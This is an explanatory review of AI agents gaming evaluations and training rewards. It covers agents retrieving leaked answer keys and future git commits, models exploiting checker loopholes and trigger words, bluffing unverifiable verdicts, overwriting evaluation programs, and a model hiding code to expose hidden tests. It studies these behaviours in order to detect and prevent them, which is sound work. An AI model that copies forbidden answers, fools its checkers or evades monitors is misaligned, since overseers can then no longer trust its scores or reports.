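When a solution has already been posted, a model can get the answer faster by looking it up than by writing a longer chain of thought. Suppose the model is right half the time without the solution and 95% of the time after finding it. By Bostrom's measure of the value of information, the solution is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the model instead reached 95% by running its own experiments, those would also be worth 0.45, so a reward for correctness doesn't distinguish the lookup from the research.

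*Answer lookup* means finding the recorded answer to a task when the designers meant the model to work it out. Like extra computing power or access, it helps most on difficult tasks, which are the ones designers most hope to learn from.

### Search agents that find the exam

Search agents, which browse the web before they answer, sometimes find a copy of the test being used to evaluate them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, and logged their sources. For about 3.4% of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the exam from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. In one log, the agent compared its own calculation with the dataset's answer and submitted the dataset's.

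The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on the whole exam by at most half a percentage point. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. So how often an agent finds the answers can depend as much on its search tools as on its training.

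Medical exam questions leak far more, because preparation sites and forums copy them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. It could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets. They also sampled 100 questions from another set, and Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of them.

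In Wang and colleagues' results, once the agent had found the answer, its accuracy was 97.5% on MedMCQA, but it got only 16 of 22 such questions right on the harder MedXpertQA, although they write that accuracy exceeds 95% however hard the task. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This estimate is less secure than the one from blocking Hugging Face, because it comes from comparing different questions as if they were equally hard. On MedMCQA, accuracy was only 62% when the agent found the question without its answer, compared with an average of 87%. Finding the question alone should hardly lower accuracy, so those questions were probably harder.

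BrowseComp tests information seeking, so models are meant to search the web, and only leaked answers are off limits. In 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection method flagged more unintended solutions, including 11 in the multi-agent test. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, it would have fallen by almost 0.9 points. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three solutions wrong without a rerun, so that correction may have lowered the score slightly too much.

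Anthropic linked the correction to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The corrected scores don't show in how many of the 11 solutions the model recognised BrowseComp and looked for its answers, rather than coming across them in a normal search.

### Fixes left in a project's history

Coding benchmarks often reuse bugs that programmers fixed years ago. The builders copy a project's repository, which holds its code and the history of its changes, and reset it to just before the fix. In Git, the usual system for tracking changes, this only moves a pointer. The later changes, called commits, stay in storage until somebody deletes them, so one command can list them all and another can display the fix.

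SWE-bench shipped its tasks in this state. Jacob Kahn reported the loophole on the benchmark's public page in 2025 (Gui, *Coding or Cheating?*, 2026), and the maintainers later removed the future commits. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then searched its own logs for such behaviour and published *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* (2025). Across 498 SWE-bench tasks, it found two in which OpenAI's o3 read newer code online and used it to fix the bug. Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at some future commits, but never at the fix itself. On 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved three and o3 solved one with help from solutions posted online. Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

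By 2026, looking up the answer was no longer rare. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Without being told which attempts had passed, it classified 57% as copying the fix from the public web and 9% as copying it from the repository's history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the history and restricted network access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

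If Opus 4.8 had needed every fix that it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32% when the network was restricted, because only 37% of its successes came from its own work. Instead, it recovered roughly 41 of the 55 percentage points that lookup had supplied, so most of the lookups were for bugs it could have fixed without help. A fix that takes no effort to find is worth looking up even if it adds very little. The restriction may also have blocked documentation that a programmer could legitimately read, so the model's dependence on leaked fixes may be even smaller.

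### Open, closed and forbidden sources

Gui tested whether models would stop looking for the answer if it were gone. Nine coding models each got three attempts at 20 tasks from three large software projects. The agents had no network access, could only read files, and worked on repositories without any future commits. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway. Agents typically tried to solve the problem first and searched when they got stuck. They looked for later branches, then for deleted commits in Git's raw storage, and then for another copy of the code anywhere on the disk. The only two tasks on which no model searched for the fix were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

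Gui's categories are broad. The most severe includes listing the machine's installed software, which a programmer might do for good reasons, and Gui accepts this explanation for one task about a faulty build. A search for unreachable commits is harder to explain this way. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It then searched the storage, the network and the disk before planning its own fix.

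Claude Opus 4.8 did none of this, apart from inspecting packages in the build task, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's figures for the same model count strongly against this. Gui's agents only had to propose a change and had no web access, while Jain's could use the web and usually found what they were looking for. Good behaviour without web access is weak evidence of how a model will behave with it.

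Neither of these tests shows an agent breaking an explicit rule, but *AuraForge* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents on security tasks, comes closer. Its developers tested 26 combinations of agent and model and measured retrieval through both the history and the network, which were reachable even though the prompt expressly forbade retrieving the reference solution. They then removed the history from their training tasks, because when they hid only the commits with the solution in preliminary experiments, agents went on exploiting what remained.

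All of the following cases come from tests of finished models:

| Test | Access to the answer | Evidence about what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | Left open by accident | Agents noted that the dataset contained the answer |
| Wang and colleagues, medical questions | Left open by accident | The agent switched to the answer it had found |
| Anthropic, BrowseComp | Search provided, leaked answers left open by accident | Unclear from the corrected scores |
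| CAISI, SWE-bench | Network provided for installing software, newer code left open by accident | o3 described its download of the fix as "a lesson" |
| Jain, SWE-bench | Left open by accident | One agent inferred that the bug was already fixed, then searched for the fix |
| Gui, 20 coding tasks | Removed or blocked | Some agents suspected a benchmark and kept searching |
| *AuraForge*, security tasks | Withheld by instruction but reachable | The prompt prohibited retrieval |

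An agent can recognise an answer key without regarding it as off limits. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded the published version of the test file it had to write and asked for the "verbatim" text. The paper reasonably treats this as proof of deliberate use, but programmers deliberately copy published code every day. Showing that an agent knew the lookup was improper requires an instruction like the one in *AuraForge*, or reasoning in which the agent says so.

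### When training rewards the lookup

Leaked answers inflate test scores, and during training they change the model itself. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a 9-billion-weight model trained on repositories that still contained the fixes. At step 10, it ran a command that looked beyond the current version of the code in about 5% of its attempts, and by step 200 it did so in 99%. The lookups raised the average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

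Group-relative training produces this growth without any planning by the model. Suppose two of eight attempts look up the fix and pass, while the other six try to repair the bug and three of them pass. The average reward is 0.625, so each pass has an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to +1.55 for the two lookups and −1.55 for the six repair attempts. Each correct repair is reinforced as strongly as a lookup, but training favors copying over repairing because half of the repair attempts fail.

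The model may also stop learning to repair code. Once all eight attempts at a task copy the fix, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Arctic-SWE* retires a task as mastered when all eight attempts in a group pass. Its main runs used repositories without the later history, but if that history were left in, this rule would remove the bugs whose fixes the model had learned to look up, including bugs it couldn't fix without looking them up.

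Other developers have seen the same behaviour in training. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi counted the commands that Qwen3-32B, an open model, used to search the history while training on uncleaned tasks, and found that the model tended to earn its reward by looking at future commits. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied missing functions from the history, leftover build files or a second source folder. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that downloaded the original source code from GitHub, where programmers publish their projects.

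Gui believes that the searching in sealed repositories is a shortcut the models learned in leaky training. This fits the rise from 5% to 99%, but Gui could not see how the nine models were trained, and a model could also have picked up the habit from text by programmers who search for existing fixes. *SWE-Master* (2026), which blocked such commands throughout training, supports Gui's view. Its model scored 58.4% when Git was allowed again in testing and 61.4% without it. The paper suggests that the model tried the shortcut but had never learned to use it well. The three-point difference may partly be chance, but the model showed no sign of the large gains that Jain found for others.

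*Arctic-SWE* distinguishes the two kinds of leak by how developers can fix them. They can correct an inflated test score by closing the leak and rerunning the test, but they have to retrain a model that has learned to look answers up.

### Blocklists and sealed repositories

A blocklist stops only the leaks people already know about. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, scores fell only modestly overall, and much of the useful material was on other sites, some of which may have held copies of the questions. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the agent found its answer on Chegg, a homework site. They also point out that flagging pages by address can treat harmless ones as leaks, since a page from a dataset site may contain the question without its answer.

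It is safer to deny all access except to a short list of approved services. *Arctic-SWE* enforces this in the network, because a model with command-line access can see and undo settings that only route its traffic through a filter. To clean the history, the developers delete every branch, tag and link to an outside copy, then purge the commits that nothing refers to any more. These commands can fail without stopping the run, and one earlier run went on for 240 steps before anybody noticed that the cleaning was missing. The developers now check afterwards that no references remain.

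An agent may still find the answer when it can reach only a short list of approved services. Jain's sealed setup lets agents reach package registries, from which programmers install software. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an agent working on a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a different released version and read its source. CAISI saw o3 do much the same with newer versions of other libraries. *MiMo-V2.6* therefore restricts alternative package versions too. Its developers also use a separate agent to look for other leaks, and they fix the ones it finds before running it again. Copies of the answer left on the machine itself, such as those in *Maco-RL*, must be removed separately.

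Sealing can also break tasks. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified became impossible to grade in *Arctic-SWE* because their tests need the internet. *One to More, More to One* (2026) keeps the tags that mark older versions, since some projects can't be built without them. These problems are small compared with the leak. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four of its agentic benchmarks allowed some form of lookup in their official versions. After its developers removed the leaked history, a model and human reviewers checked the attempts and found no significant cheating.

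### Fresh questions and rewards that depend on the source

Fresh questions deal with leaks that no filter can catch, including answers that a model remembers from training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) keeps renewing its questions for this reason. According to The Decoder, its developers found that search agents rely heavily on what they learned in training, so older benchmarks reveal less about their ability to do research than people had assumed. Jain prefers tests built from private code, which isn't on any public page. The answer to a question about next month's events can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet.

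Keeping a training set fresh is much harder, since a single run can need thousands of tasks with reliable checks. *Arctic-SWE* drew 7,500 tasks from public collections. New questions also don't remove a habit that a model already has. The model may still spend its time searching for an answer that isn't there, as Gui's agents did, and the search may lead it into files unrelated to the task.

Developers can instead make the reward depend on how the model got its answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds a monitor that reads the record of each attempt during training, including its commands, network traffic and opened files. The monitor corrects the reward for suspicious successes that depended on a shortcut. According to Bostrom, the rule that information never has negative value assumes agents aren't transparent to other agents. A monitor that can see what the model read breaks this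 assumption, so reading the answer may lose the model more reward than it gains.

The less often the model is right unaided, the larger the share of lookups such a monitor has to catch. Suppose that it catches a fraction *d* of lookups and reduces their reward to 0. In the opening example, a lookup then has an expected reward of 0.95(1 − *d*), and working unaided has 0.5, so working unaided is better rewarded once *d* exceeds about 47%. If the model is right only 5% of the time unaided, *d* has to exceed about 95%. For comparison, the detector that Wang and colleagues built for leaked answers caught 83% of the cases that people had identified in one set of questions. At that rate, a lookup would still have the higher expected reward on any question that the model gets right unaided less than about 16% of the time. Giving a caught lookup a lower reward than an honest failure would reduce the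 detection rate needed, but it would also increase the penalty for ordinary research that the monitor wrongly flagged as a lookup.

Rewarding citations is a gentler approach, but it addresses a different problem, which is helping a reader or auditor see where the answer came from. A model can satisfy a citation term like the one in *DEEPRUBRIC* by citing the page that contains the answer key, and may do so more easily than a model that pieced the answer together from ten articles. Rewarding citations reduces lookup only if somebody also decides which sources don't count and checks that the model named the ones it used.

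### When a found answer is what the user wants

A user with a broken program rarely cares whether the model writes the fix itself. If the project's maintainers fixed the bug last month, their patch is probably better tested than anything the model would write, and the best advice may be to install the new version. *One to More, More to One* concedes that a retrieved patch may work perfectly well, and objects only that it doesn't measure the ability to solve the task. Jain makes a similar allowance for tests of how well agents use the surroundings of a real project, where broad access can be part of the job. On this view, much of what developers call cheating would be competent work in a different setting.

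The reply is right about most everyday use, and it explains why not every lookup is misbehaviour. It is less convincing about training, which is meant to build a skill that carries over to unsolved problems. A model that learns to find recorded fixes has gained a useful skill, but one it can't use on a bug that nobody has fixed.

Even for a user, a looked-up answer is only as reliable as its source. The Perplexity agent was right to drop its own calculation, which was wrong. If the answer key had been wrong instead, the agent would have replaced a correct answer with a false one and still earned the reward. A user can guard against this if the output includes a note that the answer was copied and from where, but a reward for the final answer alone does not encourage the model to include one.

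## When does training favour fooling the checker over being right?

A fix copied from a project's history usually works, but training can also reward wrong answers, because the reward goes to whatever the checker accepts. A *false pass* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a *false failure* is a correct answer that it rejects. *Checker gaming* means earning the reward without meeting the intended standard, so what counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers wanted sound reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false pass. The attempt at 17 × 24 that reached 408 through two cancelling slips would then be a false pass.

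### Two shortcuts in a group of ten

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem. Eight are honest, each with a 20% chance of passing the tests. The other two use a shortcut, such as returning stored outputs for the most likely test inputs. The shortcut passes 60% of the time but never solves the problem. The expected average reward is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. Before division by the standard deviation, the shortcut's expected advantage is 0.60 − 0.28 = +0.32, and an honest attempt's is 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08.

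An honest attempt that passes gets the same positive push as a shortcut that passes. But four in five honest attempts fail, so on average training makes honest work rarer. If honest attempts get no better in the meantime, this is what happens as the shortcut spreads:

| Shortcuts out of 10 | Average reward | Shortcut's advantage | Honest attempt's advantage | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
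| 2 | 0.28 | +0.32 | −0.08 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.52 | +0.08 | −0.32 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0 | – | 0% |

The reward more than doubles while the model stops solving problems. If honest attempts passed 70% of the time, the average would start at 0.68 and the shortcut's advantage would be −0.08, so training would discourage it. The model also has to try the shortcut before training can reinforce it. If it used the shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in a thousand groups of ten attempts would contain it. Training therefore favours fooling the checker when a shortcut passes more often than honest attempts and the model already uses it occasionally. The first condition is easiest to meet on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely pass.

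### Random errors mostly slow learning

Many checker errors have nothing to do with any trick. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors strike at random, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.7. Correct answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, but the difference is 0.7 instead of the 1 a perfect checker would give, so training moves in the right direction more slowly. At *J* = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers get more reward on average than correct ones.

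Models can learn from very noisy rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves a *J* of only 0.2. The open model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run's.

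Reward errors do more harm to some models and training set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although *J* was 0.4, for which the formula predicts only slower learning. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A run of fixed length can also stop before a slowed model has caught up. On code generation with *J* fixed at 0.3, false passes did more harm than false failures. Models ended at 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 without errors.

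Errors in real test suites aren't random, but they can be just as harmless as random ones. In another study from the survey, gaps in the tests of MBPP, the set of short programming problems, inflated the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the model didn't produce more falsely accepted programs over 800 training steps. Each gap let through specific wrong programs on a single problem, so the model had no general trick to learn.

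### Errors that a model can trigger

A systematic error depends on a feature of the response, such as a word or format. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in arithmetic tasks, in work that Gupta and Joshi summarise. When the word "python" triggered a false pass, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small. Across the experiments, the damage followed the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model initially produced it. The same two quantities decide the outcome in the group of ten.

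Language models used as checkers have unintended triggers that make them accept a response. Some accept a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run with such a checker, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained became the words "Thought Process:". A checker can also shape behaviour by rejecting correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected correct answers in English.

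Rule-based checkers can also have natural loopholes, as Helff and colleagues found with their logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and lists which trains go east. The model has to write a short rule that fits all of them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Because a rule can take many equivalent forms, the checker tests only whether the answer gives each train in the puzzle the right direction, without comparing it to a reference rule. A list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" therefore also passes.

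To detect such lists, the researchers test every answer a second time with new names for the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first test and fails the second. These are the results on the 250 hardest of the 1,000 puzzles:

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
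| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Eight models classed as not RLVR-trained | 0–14% | 0 |

More than 90% of all shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles, as expected if shortcuts raise reward most where the model can't solve the puzzle properly. But difficulty alone isn't enough to produce shortcuts. At low effort, GPT-5 mini solved few of the hardest puzzles and took no shortcuts, and it took more as it was allowed to reason for longer. The extra reasoning seems to have helped it find the loophole as well as the intended rule.

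Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The comparison supports this only loosely, because Olmo 3 had such training and took no shortcuts, though Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took some. OpenAI also hasn't published how it trained the GPT-5 models. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the weaker test and the other by the stricter test. With the weaker test as the reward, scores on both tests rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared when the stricter test was the reward.

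GPT-5 once phrased its list as a general rule, which Helff and colleagues see as a sign that training rewards concealment. This is weak evidence, since the checker rewards an undisguised list just as much. The model may simply have been following the instruction to give a rule.

### Seven weakened checkers

A rising reward can mean that a model is improving or that it is fooling the checker, and the designers usually can't tell which without a better checker. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute the true score of every attempt. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model must state the decision and cite the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can try them all and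 work out exactly which features caused the decision.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-weight model for 150 steps with this exact checker, and then with seven kinds of weakened checker. The true score started at 0.731 out of 1. Two scores for the same checker come from two separate runs:

| Checker | Weakness | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any list long enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
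| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads one feature in 20 at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads about one feature in seven | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads three features in ten | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
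| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read which features the answer cites | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its answers when trained with the sufficiency and recall checkers. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. With the outcome-only checker, nearly every attempt contained the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the attempts earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

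The noise looks more harmful here than in the studies where 15% did little damage, but here it affects far more attempts. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of attempts contain at least one misreading. The outdated checker scored explanations far too low but did no measurable harm. It still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and group-relative training depends mostly on the ranking.

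Arunkumar and colleagues estimated the risk that training would favour fooling the checker before they trained anything. They wrote pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker scored the worse one higher. The sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time, and the outcome-only checker did no better than chance. At the same rate of misranking, checkers that scored too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

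This ratio shouldn't be taken as a general constant. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model, the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations, but none accounted for the difference. One of their results does fit the group of ten, in which a model has to be able to perform the trick. The sufficiency checker barely affected a weak starting model, but a better-prepared version of the same model learned to exploit it.

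### Why some tricks spread and others die out

Reward can rise while correctness falls, even if the model at first gets more correct answers accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* with a checker that never rejects a correct answer. If the checker accepts half of a model's answers and 20% of those are wrong, the model is right 40% of the time. If acceptance then rises to 60% but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, the model's reward has gone up but it is right only 36% of the time.

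Moya and colleagues derive when this wrong share, *q*, grows:

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

Here *G* stands for correct answers, *H* for false passes and *N* for rejected answers. Each *s̄* is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes that group of answers more likely. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours false passes over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so false passes can help make themselves more common.

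In their simplest simulations, the starting share of false passes among accepted answers determined the outcome. At 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The condition describes a single moment in training, so it can hold early and fail later, or the reverse.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, add a reason why two equally common errors can have opposite fates. They start from a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best possible policy under that penalty is

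$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. A correct answer and a false pass have the same reward *r*, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the model starts with a 40% chance of the correct answer and a 10% chance of the false pass, the ratio stays at four to one however much reward it gains. In this ideal case the model inherits its tendency to fool the checker, and training neither strengthens nor weakens it relative to honest success.

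Real training departs from the ideal because the model uses the same weights for every question. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. If the checker accepts 37 for 6 × 7 but rejects it on every other problem, training discourages the model each time it writes 37 elsewhere, which also makes it less likely to answer 37 to 6 × 7. If the checker accepts 37 on every problem, being rewarded for it elsewhere makes the model more likely to give that answer to 6 × 7.

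The checker made the same number of errors in every version of the experiment. At the start, about 13% of the answers it accepted were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer that the checker accepted, this share fell to 2.5% and the model ended with 97% accuracy. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share rose to 16% and accuracy was 84%. The difference was much larger with ordinary GRPO, where the shared wrong answer began to spread once the checker accepted it on more than about a quarter of the problems. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

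This may explain why the gaps in the MBPP tests stayed harmless, while tricks that work on any task, such as editing a test file, can come to dominate. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this only as a hypothesis. Their model has about 100,000 weights, they planted the errors themselves, and whether false passes became more or less common also depended on the size of the training steps.

### When a bluff pays

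Training sometimes rewards an answer that no checker can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ask a model whether a short program is correct. If the model says "buggy", it has to give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No set of tests can confirm "correct", so that answer is always rewarded without a check, even when the program is buggy.

Let *b* be the payment for the unchecked verdict, *r* the payment for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's failing input works. An honest attempt then earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*, so honesty should survive if

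$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

One of the code models had a *p* of 0.735, so if the reward for a confirmed bug is 1, the reward for an unchecked "correct" has to be less than 0.735. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles that stood in for code, and no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. The same rule applies to a reward for "I don't know". Setting that reward at 0.8 would teach a model that is right 70% of the time to say "I don't know" instead of answering.

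Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered, because the model got better at finding proof before bluffing replaced its honest attempts. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate. Honest attempts earned the same average reward under both at first, but the lottery's reward did not rise as the model improved. At a ratio of 0.95 on the logic puzzles, all four runs with the checker recovered and all four with the lottery collapsed.

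A larger reward for finding bugs isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Starting with a large reward and cutting it once the model had improved worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs at a ratio of 0.92. The same model trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

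The model could bluff while still representing the truth internally. On the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still identify the right verdict after the model's honesty collapsed.

### The condition in the old design

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their main design the *counterfactual oracle*. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer and an automated system scores the answer instead, so it can't earn reward by persuading a reader. They state that this works only if the automated system is "not vulnerable to manipulation". If an answer made of a single colon could get the top score, the oracle would have an incentive to give it, and people would get the same useless answer when they did read its output.

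A model in training finds only the false passes it happens to produce, while an oracle of unlimited intelligence would find any that exist. This limit gives designers some protection today, but the protection shrinks as models explore more and as designers give them access to the system that scores them. In one coding experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that could overwrite its evaluation program ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

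Moya and colleagues prove that designers can't detect gaming from the checker's verdicts alone. Their argument compares two worlds in which the checker accepts exactly the same answers. All of these answers are correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Training goes identically in both, down to every reward and every change to the weights, so no monitor that relies only on the record of training can tell the worlds apart. In practice, people know more than the record contains. For example, anyone who reads a list of train names where a rule should be can see that the checker has been fooled. The proof shows that detecting gaming requires such outside knowledge, which people may lack on questions beyond human expertise.

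### Three scores for one model

Tests of ability also rely on checkers that models can fool. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) assessed the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent program. It counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

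The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting the attempts as failures is METR's normal rule, but it probably underestimates the model, which might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving them out discards data from some of the most informative tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

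METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded from its wider assessment that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. METR also warns that evaluation prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published summary.

### Repairs and what they cost

Researchers have tested a range of repairs, and some are cheap. Gupta and Joshi collect these results:

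| Repair | Result | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks the answers that a rule-based checker rejects | Accuracy rises by 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step, and nobody has reported its own false passes |
| A rule-based checker combined with a model | Accuracy rises by 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Training a judge to reject known triggers | Average false passes in a run fall from 655 to 42 | A new search finds triggers that work 9% to 31% of the time |
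| Securing the graders of tool-using agents | Exploits fall from 6.5% to 0.8% | Each environment needs separate work |
| Repairing code tests and running them to confirm the repair | 9 of 11 exploitable tasks fixed | $3.60 |
| Using a trusted checker at every second step | Prevents collapse | Half of training needs the trusted checker, and the model keeps producing the trigger |

The first two repairs mainly address false failures. They wouldn't stop a model from exploiting a false pass, and adding a language model to the checker may introduce new false passes. Tests written by a language model also need checking, since in one study 61.9% of such tests rejected the known correct fix.

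The renaming test for the train puzzles takes little extra work, because it runs the same check on a relabelled puzzle. But it works only because the designers understood that loophole. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly recommend that any reward for citing enough reasons should also penalise irrelevant ones. Li, Pandey and Chen tested which errors to fix first when designers can't fix them all. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of false passes. Removing the wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered wrong answers left it with 90.9%. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's score stayed above 97% in all cases, so it did not reflect the difference.

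Designers can also have someone audit a sample of the accepted answers. In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, the model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then used audited answers to train the model away from false passes, adjusting the update so that it didn't slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

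The test conditions were favourable because there was one obvious trick, the researchers had deliberately taught it to the model beforehand, and a program could determine whether any answer they audited was correct. Outside such a test, an audit needs an expert or a better checker, and even a quarter of the accepted answers in a large training run may be far more than experts can read.

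## Have such systems reached outside their tasks for compute or access?

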